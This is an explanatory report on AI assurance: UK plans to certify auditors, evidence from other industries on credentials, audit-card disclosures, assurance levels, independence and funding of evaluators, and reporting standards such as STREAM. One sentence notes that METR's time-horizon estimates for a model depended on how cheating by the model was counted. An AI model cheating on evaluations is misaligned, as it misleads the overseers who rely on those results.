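Corporate auditors have more courses to choose from, but no standard route into the work. In September 2025, a practitioner quoted in *Where will AI assurance skills come from*, an article by ICAEW, the accountants' institute for England and Wales, said that there was "no university course for this" and that people had to teach themselves. In the same article, a representative of BCS, the UK's chartered institute for IT, thought that assurance professionals needed a basic grasp of statistics and Bayesian probability (the mathematics of updating a belief from evidence).

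The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports research with the Alan Turing Institute on what AI auditors need to know. All auditors need to understand risks, laws, ethics and the sector in which a system operates. They must also be able to judge a system's effects on society as well as its technical compliance. People who audit a company's governance need more leadership and strategic skills, while those who test models need deeper technical knowledge. The research found that assurance firms mostly train their own staff, because outside courses are expensive and often of little practical use to auditors.

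Existing certificates and training may each provide some of the skills needed for AI auditing. The roadmap mentions the AI governance certificate from the IAPP (an association of privacy professionals) and a BCS certificate in the ethical building of AI. It also mentions training in cybersecurity, data science and internal audit, but concludes that newcomers have no clear and accessible route into AI auditing.

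BABL AI, which audits AI systems and trains auditors, has a programme aimed more directly at the job. *An Interview with Mert Çuhadaroğlu* (Werner, 2025), published on the company's own website, describes the programme from the perspective of Çuhadaroğlu, who manages the training. The students include lawyers, auditors, privacy specialists, risk managers and former teachers. They do not need a technical background, though people without one can find the lessons on statistics and bias testing hard. Çuhadaroğlu, who used to work in banking and insurance, spent much more time on some topics when taking the course than technically trained classmates did.

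Students finish with an exam and a project in which they assess an AI system. They map what information goes into the system and what decisions and actions follow, then assess the risks, design controls, and test for bias and accuracy. Most recent projects have covered large language models used in hiring, education, healthcare or pharmaceuticals. Students can do much of the work with an ordinary chatbot, giving it instructions for a particular task and testing it under different conditions. This is reasonable practice for auditing a company that has built a product on someone else's model, but it would not prepare students to test an unreleased model with its safeguards lowered or to inspect how a developer trained it.

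BABL AI does not promise that graduates can start auditing alone. Both Çuhadaroğlu and its chief executive say new auditors still need supervision and mentoring. According to Werner, some graduates who also hold certificates from larger organisations say BABL AI taught them how to do the work. That claim comes from the company selling the course, and the article gives no figures on how graduates perform afterwards. Few employers advertise for an "AI auditor" yet. More often, banks, consulting firms and internal audit departments give AI duties to existing staff.

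The UK government found it hard to judge the quality of existing certificates. None came from an organisation accredited by the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), the national body responsible for checking certifiers, though this does not show that the courses are bad.

### Certify people, processes or firms?

In its September 2025 roadmap, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology considers three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance in the UK. The government could support certificates for individual professionals, certificates for the methods they use, or accreditation for the firms that employ them. It chose to start with certificates for professionals.

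Certifying people could take two forms. A professional certificate shows that someone has developed knowledge of a subject, usually through training. Registration assesses a person's existing skills and experience against professional standards, as with teachers and dentists. Employers could use either to find qualified staff, and assurance firms could use them to impress clients. The roadmap's model is the UK Cyber Security Council, which wrote a general standard of competence for cybersecurity workers and then defined specialisms within it.

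Process certification would give a firm a quality mark for a particular method, such as its way of testing for bias. The British Standards Institution (BSI) already sells a service that tests algorithms and datasets using published technical standards, and the roadmap suggests that certification against such a standard could reassure clients that the tests are consistent. But assurance firms often combine methods to suit a client, so one certificate might cover only a small part of a job. Certification can also be slow. Under the Common Criteria, which certifies the security of computer products, it took six months to a year on average, and many firms decided it was too expensive. A firm might have to keep using a certified method after better ones had appeared. The government also worried that certifying methods would suggest that experts agreed on them when they did not.

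Accreditation applies to organisations, and in the UK, UKAS assesses whether they can test, inspect or certify competently and impartially. This would let clients check a firm without knowing its staff, and recognition could extend to other countries. But the government saw little prospect of writing general requirements for all the firms in this market, because they do such different things. UKAS also had few standards to accredit them against. The government thought that in the near term firms could more easily seek certification of their management systems, which would show that they had procedures for delivering a consistent service.

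The government thus started with people partly because the alternatives were not ready. The roadmap also warns that setting up a regulator and a professional standard immediately might be premature, and proposes to begin with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the necessary skills. A certificate or register would come later, perhaps starting with auditors, whose work is more mature than other kinds of assurance.

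Certifying individuals does not improve auditors' access to information or the terms of their contracts. The government recognised the access problem and asked for a list of the information that different kinds of assurance require.

### The consortium

In June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, the government convened a consortium led by BCS to write the code and the skills framework. Its core members include UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory, the Chartered Quality Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and two independent experts. Several core members write standards or check compliance with them, but no organisation in the core group mainly tests frontier models.

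The technology trade association techUK leads an advisory group that represents industry. In *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), techUK says it will speak for companies that build, buy and deploy AI. These companies know what information they can reasonably give an auditor, but they also have an interest in limiting it, and the consortium is supposed to recommend what auditors should receive.

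BCS lists five strands of work, each with something to deliver in the first year:

- a framework of the skills and knowledge that assurance professionals need;
- a voluntary code of ethics and a process for registering people who follow it;
- requirements for access to information, which differ between kinds of assurance;
- recommendations on data standards and on making UK qualifications compatible with those abroad;
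- a plan for the profession's growth, including whether to certify its members or register them.

techUK's *One year on* (2026) reported that the consortium was still working on the code and the framework in late September 2026. It also observed that the sector had no agreed description of competence, no clear career paths and no professional body to uphold standards. The consortium has until about June 2027, the end of its initial one-year term, to finish. Even if it finishes on time, it will have produced only a voluntary code and a basis for certification, and somebody will still have to write exams or assess applicants.

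BCS has been campaigning for a stronger measure, mandatory professional registration. In a YouGov survey of more than 2,000 UK adults for BCS, 85% thought IT professionals should have to join a public register if their systems affect the public (Engineering Council, *AI professionals should be professionally registered reveals new BCS report*, 2025). Emma Logan, the deputy president of BCS, told a conference in September 2026 that four out of five members wanted recognised training or certification in AI ethics (O'Sullivan, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*, 2026). Both surveys show demand for credentials but aren't evidence that credentials work. BCS would also gain influence and probably members if registration became normal.

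### Checking the certifiers

A company that wants to show it manages AI responsibly can already ask a certification body to audit it against ISO 42001, a management standard that some auditors have criticised for its loose criteria. If the company passes, it gets a certificate. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS, is responsible for checking the certification body.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the certification bodies. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for organisations that certify management systems, by adding rules specific to AI, including what auditors must be competent to do. Before it was published, an accreditation body could check that a certifier was impartial and well run, but had no international standard for what the certifier's auditors should know about AI. When the UK government published its roadmap, UKAS was still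 piloting accreditation for ISO 42001 certification.

An accredited certifier should be less likely to sell a certificate to any company that pays. But ISO/IEC 42006 cannot make ISO 42001 more demanding, so a competent auditor may still have to pass a company with a poor risk assessment process. Accreditation for this work also does not show that the certifier can test an AI model, because auditing a management system mainly involves checking documents and interviewing staff.

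### Do credentials improve audits?

Other industries have used training, standards and licences for much longer, and researchers have measured some of the effects. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews this evidence and its implications for AI audits.

Training has the strongest supporting evidence. In one study, food safety inspectors who looked at the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. A randomised trial then found that training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent. Because participants were chosen at random, the programme probably caused the improvement, but the trial does not show how much a course would achieve without peer review.

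Another study, of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, found that better-trained teams reported significantly more violations. The researchers analysed existing audits, so the result is weaker evidence of cause than the trial. Companies might send their best-trained teams to the factories where they expect the most violations. The study also found that auditors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before, which suggests that experience with a client can worsen an auditor's judgement as well as improve it.

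Inspecting auditors after they enter the profession also seems to help. After the Enron scandal, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee the firms that audit listed companies. A study cited by Raji and colleagues found that its inspections improved audits partly by prompting weaker auditors to leave the market. Another study found that auditors the board could inspect did better work than those it could not, most of whom were abroad. Accountants already had to pass exams before the board existed, but the inspections checked their actual work, and they could lose business if that work was bad.

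The evidence for licensing, where the law requires a permit to practise, is much weaker. Several studies found that making it harder or easier to become a certified public accountant had no meaningful effect on the quality of accountants. Another found that stricter licensing of dentists did not improve patients' average dental health. For teachers, one study linked stricter rules to a wider spread of pupils' test scores, while others found no effect on scores. Licensing can also reduce the supply of professionals, which would be a serious problem in AI evaluation, where employers already struggle to find people.

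Raji and colleagues conclude that the research strongly supports training, standards and accreditation for AI auditors, while the case for licences is mixed. By accreditation they mean recognition by a professional organisation, which can include what the UK roadmap calls certification. Their conclusion about accreditation goes further than their evidence. They show that it is common wherever the audited company chooses and pays its auditor, but cite no study in which accreditation itself improved audits. The supporting results come from training and from inspections of auditors' work. An accreditation scheme that includes both would have good precedents, while one that consists of an exam and an annual fee would be more like the licensing schemes that had little effect.

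Their examples also show that an accreditor needs to be able to punish bad work. The US Food and Drug Administration can withdraw accreditation from a food auditor who approved a supplier later linked to an outbreak of illness, or who refuses to hand over records. If an AI certificate could not be withdrawn, its holder would have much less reason to be careful.

Better training may not help much if the client can replace an auditor who finds too many problems. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when a central fund paid them than when the audited firm did. Car owners who can choose an inspector tend to choose a lenient one. These findings concern who chooses and pays auditors rather than how skilled they are, and a certificate would not change who chooses or pays them.

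None of these studies involved AI auditors. An experienced colleague can check a food inspector's work by visiting the same kitchen and judging whether the inspector applied the health code correctly. AI auditors often have no settled code, and two experts may disagree about which test to use. Raji and colleagues also acknowledge that their evidence is selective, mixes public inspections with private audits and comes mainly from the United States. It is more useful for choosing which features to include in a scheme than for predicting how much AI audits would improve.

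### When to start certifying

The argument for starting early is that demand for assurance already exists. Logan told the conference that organisations were becoming desperate for it, even though people in the field still used the term in different ways and career routes were still developing. Training companies already sell certificates, and clients cannot easily compare them. If the government and professional bodies wait until AI methods settle down, clients may spend years relying on whichever certificate is marketed best.

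Certifying evaluators too early could also hold back better methods, because whoever writes the exam must decide which methods are correct. In frontier evaluation, the right answers can change within months. For example, METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended so heavily on how METR counted cheating that it trusted none of them. A 2026 exam could hardly have asked candidates for the right way to count, and an official answer might have discouraged evaluators from looking for a better one.

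METR wrote in a 2026 job advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, that its evaluations inform important decisions but do not yet run with the scale, reliability and speed needed for a fixed role in regulation. It was hiring engineers to change that. If one of the most experienced evaluators still has this problem, a certificate in frontier evaluation would certify people in methods that are not ready for regulatory use.

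The UK government rejected process certification for much the same reason. Its plan to certify people avoids only part of the problem, because if a certificate covers knowledge of testing methods, its examiners must also choose between those methods. This is less of a problem for a code of ethics. Whatever tests they use, auditors can agree to disclose shares in a client, refuse payment that depends on the result, and report the limits of their access.

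An exam would also pose little risk of obstructing progress in areas where the methods are older, such as bias tests for predictive models or inspections of a company's records. A general certificate in "AI assurance" would be harder to justify, because little of the skill used in those areas carries over to frontier models.

Frontier evaluators could meanwhile adopt the kind of peer review that helped food inspectors. Two teams could assess the same model separately, compare their conclusions and work out why they differed. Evaluators could do this without agreeing on a syllabus, but developers would have to give both teams access and enough time for two assessments.

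## Proposals for reporting who the auditors are and on what terms they worked

Few certificates yet show whether an evaluator is competent, and none can show that an evaluator was independent in a particular case. Several groups want evaluators to include information about both in their reports. The most detailed template is the audit card from Staufer and colleagues. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed rules on shareholdings, contracts and former employers as well as on reporting. Under a third proposal, modelled on accountancy, auditors would check a system against published criteria and say whether it passed.

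### Where the audit card came from

Staufer and colleagues searched for papers on AI auditing, evaluation and reporting. Only eight looked relevant, so they added papers on neighbouring subjects, such as transparency and the design of technical tests, for a total of 25. From these they listed 24 things a report might cover, including the auditors' access, their pay and any review of their work. They scored each paper on each item, giving 2 if the item was a central argument, 1 if it was a minor one and 0 if the paper did not mention it.

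After four rounds of revision and advice from experts, they sorted the 24 items into three principles and six features. The principles apply to the whole report. Auditors should give justifications for their choices, such as why a certain puzzle measures hacking skill. They should state their assumptions, for instance about how much time an attacker would have, and they should admit the limitations of their findings. The six features are more specific:

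- who the auditors are;
- what they evaluated, and for what purpose;
- how they evaluated it;
- what access and resources they had;
- integrity, which covers how the developer chose and paid them and what conflicts of interest they have;
- review and communication.

The scores measure how much researchers have written about a disclosure, not whether it helps readers. Method was a central argument in 17 of the 25 papers, but integrity was central in only eight, and 14 did not mention it. Only four papers discussed contracts or pay, and one of those was a guide to documenting datasets. The AI literature therefore gives little support for the card's questions about money. Research on auditors in other industries supports them better.

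### Questions about the auditors

The full checklist has dozens of questions, and each part lists the most important first. The table paraphrases the main questions about the auditors and their terms of work, and adds what a reader could infer from the answers. "Black-box" access means auditors can only send inputs and read outputs, while "white-box" access lets them inspect the model's internal workings.

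| Question | What a reader can infer from the answer |
|---|---|
| **Who** | |
| What relevant expertise and experience do the auditors have? | Whether they could have found the problem. If nobody on the team knows virology, a reassuring result about biological weapons means little. |
| Did they train for this evaluation, and with whom? | Whether they knew the system well, and whether they may have learned the developer's view of its risks. |
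| Whose perspectives do they represent? | Which harms they might overlook. |
| **Access and resources** | |
| Did they have black-box or white-box access, and were the safeguards on? | Whether the result describes the model itself or only the product that customers use. |
| What did the developer withhold? | Where a problem could remain undetected. |
| How much time, staff and computing power did they have, and did they finish the planned tests? | Whether "we found nothing" might mean "we ran out of time". |
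| **Integrity** | |
| Who chose the auditors, and how? | Whether the developer could have shopped around for a lenient one. |
| What ties do they have to the developer, including past payments? | Who would gain from a good result. A tie is a reason for caution but does not prove bias. |
| How did they get paid, and did the amount depend on the result? | How strong the temptation was. Even a fixed fee leaves the hope of another contract. |
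| What did the contract stop them from saying? | Whether the absence of bad news means anything. |
| **Review and communication** | |
| Who reviewed the work, and what changed as a result? | How likely it is that someone would have caught a mistake. |
| How can readers report an error? | Whether a mistake is likely to get corrected after publication. |
| Who received which findings, and what is missing from the public version? | Whether anyone outside the company has seen all the evidence. |

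An auditor's existing relationship with a developer can be harmless in one evaluation and worrying in another. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, gives several reasons for hiring outsiders, including confirming safety claims and supplementing the developer's own expertise. A developer that needs a virologist can reasonably hire one it already knows, but that choice deserves more suspicion if the developer wants outsiders to confirm that its model is safe.

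Staufer and colleagues include auditors' demographic and cultural background among the details to report, since it may influence what they notice. Outside critics have focused more on auditors' beliefs. Curi reports attacks on some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Employees may want to keep such details private, especially if they work on sensitive subjects like weapons.

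Staufer and colleagues suggest publishing anonymous, aggregate data instead, but they did not test whether readers find it useful. This should work better for an institute with 100 staff than for a team of three, whose members would be easy to identify. Aggregation can also hide important details. If the data show that one of ten auditors used to work for the developer, readers may not learn whether that person fixed the software or wrote the conclusions.

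### When a finding expires

The card also has a place for obsolescence criteria, the changes that would make an evaluation out of date. Suppose evaluators test a model in March without internet access, give it an hour for each task, and find that it cannot break into a company's network. They could state in their report that the finding no longer holds if the developer connects the model to the internet, trains it substantially further or gives it more time. If the developer adds a web browser in June, a customer who reads the report in July knows not to rely on the finding, even though it was correct in March.

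Some changes are outside the developer's control. For example, somebody might discover a way of prompting similar models that makes them much better at hacking. This is a concern because, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

Brundage and colleagues would attach such conditions to certificates, and auditors would flag or downgrade a certificate after an important change. Under their proposal, auditors might also examine a company's governance once or twice a year, review each major release, and use software to monitor a model's everyday behaviour continuously. Nobody has agreed how large a change must be to require a new assessment. Customers often cannot tell when a change has happened, so the system depends on monitoring or on the developer telling the auditor.

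### One disclosure, done badly and done well

In this invented example, a small evaluator called Larkfield has tested Model K for a developer called Northgate. A poor disclosure might read:

> Larkfield is an independent evaluator with a team of leading experts. We had extensive access to Model K before its release. After rigorous testing, we found no evidence that it could meaningfully assist cyberattacks. We have no conflicts of interest.

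Every sentence could be defensible, depending on what Larkfield means by "extensive" and "conflicts". A disclosure that answered the checklist would be longer:

> Three penetration testers, each with at least four years' experience, and two machine learning engineers worked on this evaluation. One of the engineers, who worked for Northgate until 14 months ago, ran tests but did not help to score them or write the conclusions. Northgate gave us black-box access to the 3 March version of Model K for 18 working days, with and without safeguards. We could read its chain of thought, but Northgate refused our request to see the model's training records. We completed 31 of 40 planned tests. Northgate chose us without an open call and paid a fixed fee of $400,000, which is 22% of our income this year. Nobody on the team owns Northgate shares or is discussing a job there, but one of our donors owns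 shares. Northgate could remove confidential information from this report but could not change or block our conclusions. It corrected two factual errors and removed the name of an internal tool, which does not affect our conclusions. A security researcher with no ties to Northgate reviewed the full report and disputed our scores on two tests, one of which we changed. Our website has a form for reporting errors. These findings expire on 30 September, or earlier if Northgate trains Model K substantially further or gives it new tools.

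The facts are the same in both versions, but Larkfield looks less independent in the second. Evaluators who disclose more could seem less credible than vaguer competitors, which is a good argument for having all evaluators answer the same questions.

Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that the extra work could burden small organisations and urgent evaluations. To limit it, they let evaluators add the information to an existing report and skip questions that do not apply. An evaluator could also reuse much of the text about its staff and funding in later reports. The burden sounds manageable, but they give no figures for how long a card takes to complete.

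Readers also cannot check most of what Larkfield says, such as whether anyone on the team is discussing a job with Northgate. Staufer and colleagues reply that other fields have dishonest auditors too, and deal with them through formal scrutiny and occasional legal action. A detailed disclosure at least makes both easier, because an investigator can disprove "nobody owns shares" more readily than "we are independent".

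Brundage and colleagues want an oversight body that could carry out these investigations, modelled on the US board that inspects financial auditors. It could have a second auditor repeat the work with the same access, and withdraw accreditation from auditors who break the rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai's company sells accredited AI assurance, so it could benefit from stricter requirements. Inspections have improved financial audits, but their effect on frontier AI audits is untested.

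### Four levels of assurance

The proposal from Brundage and colleagues came out of AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit that Brundage co-founded. Its co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, so some evaluators helped write proposals for their own field. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* lists the institute's funders, among them the AI Underwriting Company and several current and former employees of frontier developers. No donor provides a majority of the money. Five companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have also offered free use of their models.

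The proposal has four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. At level 1, auditors take most of the company's statements on trust. At level 4, they assume the company may be trying to deceive them.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could still miss | Estimated cost | Expected to be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions and some internal information | Abilities that are hard to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already in January 2026 |
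| 2: moderate | At least several months; partial access to internals, internal documents, staff interviews | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3: high | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
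| 4: very high | Continuous; several audit teams, tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The costs are loose estimates, and the dates for levels 3 and 4 depended on large investments beginning soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They think governments might need level 4 to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

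The levels would help readers compare conclusions that sound alike. Larkfield's 18 working days of testing would be roughly level 1. At level 2, auditors would also repeat some of Northgate's own tests and check that staff had followed the company's release procedure. They would examine Northgate's other models too, because a company can have a well-protected public model and a riskier one that only its employees use.

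An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible, so a high assurance level does not mean that the company is safe. Publishing the level without the conclusion could easily give the wrong impression.

### Shares, contracts and former employers

Brundage and colleagues propose stricter independence rules at higher levels. Level 1 requires ordinary disclosure of conflicts of interest. Level 2 adds published contract terms, income from a range of clients, and cooling-off periods, during which people who move between a developer and an audit firm cannot work on audits of that developer. From level 3, someone other than the audited company must fund the audit.

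Under the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, lead auditors could not directly own shares in a company they audit. Other team members could if they disclosed it, because so many experts hold such shares that excluding them all might leave too few auditors. Former employees of private companies often cannot sell their shares quickly, and almost anyone with a pension may own a little of a large developer through an index fund. Brundage and colleagues leave the detailed rules for such cases to later work.

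They also leave open how much an auditor may earn from one client. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees, which Larkfield would exceed. But there are few frontier developers, so a specialist firm might find it hard to stay below such a limit.

Cooling-off periods have a similar problem, since the people who best understand a developer's systems may have just left it. As a compromise, a former employee who left recently could do narrow technical work under a lead auditor from outside, but the lead auditor might then become a figurehead. Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing.

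They also want standard contract terms. Developers currently negotiate a separate, confidential contract with each evaluator, so they can favour whoever accepts the weakest terms. Under the AI Evaluator Forum's baseline standard, AEF-1, payment cannot depend on results, and evaluators choose their own methods and disclose potential conflicts of interest. AVERI staff helped write it, but Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed one for audits.

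*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) is much more critical. It argues that the employment rules in AEF-1 miss recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. As an example, Bak-Coleman imagines a man who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister and starts an evaluation firm with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a lucrative job there.

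Adding questions to the disclosure form would close several of these gaps, which is why Larkfield's better statement covers job offers and donors. Bak-Coleman's point about future access is harder to address, because an evaluator who wants to test the developer's next model has an incentive to be lenient about the current one, and disclosing that incentive does not remove it.

### Full reports and public summaries

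To protect trade secrets and security details, the AVERI-led proposal would give the full report only to the company's board, relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators. Other employees could get a lightly redacted version. The company could publish a summary, and the auditor would confirm that it was fair. Arbitrators would settle disputes about redactions.

Staufer and colleagues also favour redaction, and note that companies already redact proprietary information when they first sell shares to the public. However, a developer could use confidentiality as an excuse to remove bad news. Under its published principles, SecureBio shows developers its reports before publication so that they can identify confidential business information, but developers have no authority to hide unfavourable results. SecureBio also withholds dangerous biological information, and says whether any redactions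 materially affect its conclusions.

With such a statement, readers who cannot see the missing material at least know whether the evaluator thinks it matters. Evaluators already use redaction, so it has been tried more than the other responses to objections. Arbitration and confirmed summaries are used in other fields but have little track record in frontier AI.

### Auditing against fixed criteria

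*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) proposes a "criterion audit" modelled on financial auditing. The auditor checks a system against a public list of requirements, each specific enough to decide clearly whether the company has met it. All the researchers worked for BABL AI, which sells such audits, and they disclose that they would benefit if audits became common.

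The process has five steps:

1. The auditor learns how the system works and what the audit will cover.
2. The company submits documents as evidence that it meets each criterion.
3. The auditor verifies the evidence, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation.
4. The auditor publishes a report, which the company may check for factual errors and important omissions.
5. The system receives a certificate that records whether it passed or failed.

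Lam and colleagues wrote 14 criteria for New York City's law on hiring tools. Eight concern the statistical analysis of how a tool treats different groups. Three require the company to make someone responsible for the risk of bias and to show that this person has done the job. The other three cover the company's risk assessment.

In this version, the company tests its own system and the auditor checks the work. Lam and colleagues argue that auditors who run the tests themselves may lack the distance to judge those tests impartially. Frontier evaluators usually run their own tests, partly because they do not want to rely on the developer's. Lam and colleagues accept that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping, while checking documents is more efficient for companies with many systems. Direct testing seems hard to do without for a frontier model, because the developer may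 not have found a dangerous ability.

The report would have to state the overall result, the auditor's formal opinion and whether the company met each criterion. It could also include a statement on independence and the level of assurance. An audit card has no verdict, so readers have to weigh the information themselves. A busy customer would probably prefer a pass or fail, but a verdict is useful only if the criteria are good. A law provides a starting point for the criteria for hiring tools, but frontier auditors have no comparable list of what makes a model safe enough.

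NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a US government report, cites a suggestion that audits should be as close as possible to a yes-or-no question if auditors can be held liable for false assurance. It also concludes that disclosing scope and method is especially important where standards do not exist. The audit card is therefore a better fit for frontier models at present than a verdict alone. Where good criteria exist, auditors could publish a verdict and a card together.

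Even a simple verdict needs an agreed meaning. Financial auditors have four types of opinion, including a "disclaimer", in which they explain why they cannot give one. AI auditors have no widely accepted equivalent. Lam and colleagues also warn that little stops an auditor from attracting clients with an easy audit, and that a firm with strict independence rules may lose business. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public.

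### Who should pay

Lam and colleagues allow the audited company to pay if there are rigorous safeguards, as in financial auditing. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* recommends an existing international standard, ISAE 3000, which treats the party that commissions an audit as separate from the party responsible for the system, so a regulator or another outsider could commission the audit instead of the company.

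Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on alternative payment models by the end of 2026. They list insurers, regulators, business customers and an industry levy as possible sources of money, without choosing one. Insurers have a reason to want accurate audits because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. The AI Underwriting Company, which funds AVERI and employs two of the co-authors, could gain from a larger role for insurance.

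Koivula and Tlaie (2025) make a more specific proposal in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, under which each leading developer would pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. They estimated that each company would contribute $10 million to $50 million at mid-2025 spending levels. Even $10 million would pay for at least 16 level 1 audits, by Brundage and colleagues' estimates.

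An independent non-profit would run the fund, and assessors would rotate so that none became too close to one developer. Assessors would also have a protected channel for reporting interference. Industry would still have some influence, because the Frontier Model Forum would provide the initial funding and companies would help set the requirements for assessors.

The best evidence for pooled funding is the randomised trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when a central fund paid them. Nobody has run a similar trial with AI auditors, whose findings are often harder to check than a factory's emissions. Even with a fund, developers could refuse access to the assessors they expected to be toughest, unless they were required to admit whichever assessor the fund chose.

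## Proposals for reporting tests and results

An evaluator with no ties to a developer can still publish a score that readers misunderstand. A model's score of 60% on a virology test could be reassuring or alarming, depending on how hard the questions were, which tools the model had and how well human experts do. Several groups have therefore proposed lists of what evaluators should report about their tests.

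The most detailed list is STREAM, which applies to tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for METR or SecureBio, published it in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. In January 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that includes CAISI, released a draft, AI 800-2. It covers automated benchmarks, sets of tasks that software can grade. The draft is mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

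OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the company's advice to outside evaluators, including those who test its own models. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), covers disclosure and is part of a series by members of an international network of government AI institutes. *Evaluation Cards* instead uses software to assemble a standard record from results that are already public.

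The table compares their main requirements. The full framework behind Evaluation Cards is much longer, so it may include some of the items that the table lists for only one of the other proposals.

| Item to report | Proposals that include it | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the test and the ability it measures | All five | Readers take a good exam score as proof of practical skill |
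| The tasks and how evaluators scored them | All five | An easy test makes a weak model look strong |
| The model's version and settings | All five | Readers apply the result to a different system |
| Limits on what the result shows | All five | A narrow finding becomes a general claim |
| Statistical uncertainty | STREAM, NIST and ISED | A lucky score looks like progress |
| What evidence would disprove the conclusion | Only STREAM | Evaluators can explain away any later result |
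| Time for interpreting results before release | Only STREAM | Nobody knows that the analysis was rushed |
| Transcripts of the model's work | Only NIST | Outsiders cannot look for cheating or grading errors |
| Expected cost of each success | Only OpenAI | A 2% success rate looks harmless even if attempts are cheap |
| Conflicts of interest | Only ISED | Readers overlook an evaluator's reasons to be lenient |
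| Whether the benchmark is still maintained | Only *Evaluation Cards* | Readers rely on an outdated test |

Conflicts of interest are also central to the audit card, so an evaluator who used an audit card and STREAM would cover most of the items in the table.

### What STREAM requires

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM because developers' reports often omit basic details of their tests. When OpenAI tested its o3 model on ProtocolQA, a public benchmark about laboratory protocols, it replaced the multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones. This made the test harder and more realistic, but readers who knew only the original benchmark could easily have misjudged the score. Such changes are useful if the developer documents them.

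The three lead authors each expanded an earlier checklist on their own, then combined their drafts and revised the result with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. STREAM has 28 criteria in six categories:

- **Threat relevance (3 criteria).** Evaluators describe who might misuse the model and how, say which scores would show that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and give a sample question.
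- **Test construction and scoring (9).** They give the number and type of questions and explain how they wrote and checked the grading criteria. If people graded the answers, the report describes those people and how often they agreed. If an AI model did the grading, it says whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or other models.
- **Elicitation (3).** They identify the exact version of the model, the safeguards in place and the methods they used to get its best performance.
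- **Model performance (3).** They report typical and best scores, the uncertainty, the number of runs and what happened under other test conditions.
- **Baseline performance (5).** They compare the model with people and describe how they recruited and motivated those people, or explain why they used another comparison.
- **Interpretation (5).** They connect the results to an overall conclusion, say what would disprove it, predict how models will do in the near future, report disagreements, and state how much time they had to interpret the results before release.

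Some of these criteria are alternatives, so a test with human graders and a human baseline, for example, would have to meet 23 of the 28. Each criterion has a minimum for partial credit and a stricter version for full credit. For example, providing a sample question earns partial credit, and full credit also requires the evaluator to say whether the question is typical of the test.

The criterion about dangerous scores is one of the most useful, because high and low scores on the same test can differ in how much evidence they provide. In an example by McCaslin and colleagues, evaluators give a model multiple-choice questions about fixing laboratory problems, on which people with an undergraduate science degree score 60%. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly cannot give expert help, since answering such questions is probably easier than helping with real experiments. A higher score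 is only weak evidence of danger and a reason to test further. Evaluators must also say whether they chose the threshold before seeing the results, since they could otherwise raise it to 70% after the model scored 65%.

STREAM counts only information in the report itself. If the paper that introduced a benchmark reports experts' scores, the evaluator still has to repeat them. This makes reports longer, but readers don't have to assemble the evidence from several documents. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers and found that many criteria took only a few sentences, so the extra length may be modest for evaluators who kept good records.

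A report can meet every criterion in McCaslin and colleagues' standard and still describe a poor test. They intended this, because they wanted reports to give outsiders enough detail to recognize a poor test. They warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

This first version also covers only benchmarks. It is not sufficient for red-teaming or for uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with an AI model than with ordinary tools such as internet search. NIST began to fill part of that gap in November 2026 with a draft on uplift studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments due by 22 February 2027.

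### NIST's draft

The practices in AI 800-2 are voluntary and follow the order of an evaluator's work: define objectives and choose benchmarks, run tests, then analyse and report results. NIST accepted comments until 31 March 2026 and does not seem to have finished the document. NIST's list of updates showed no final version in early December, and guidance that the international network completed in July cites the January draft.

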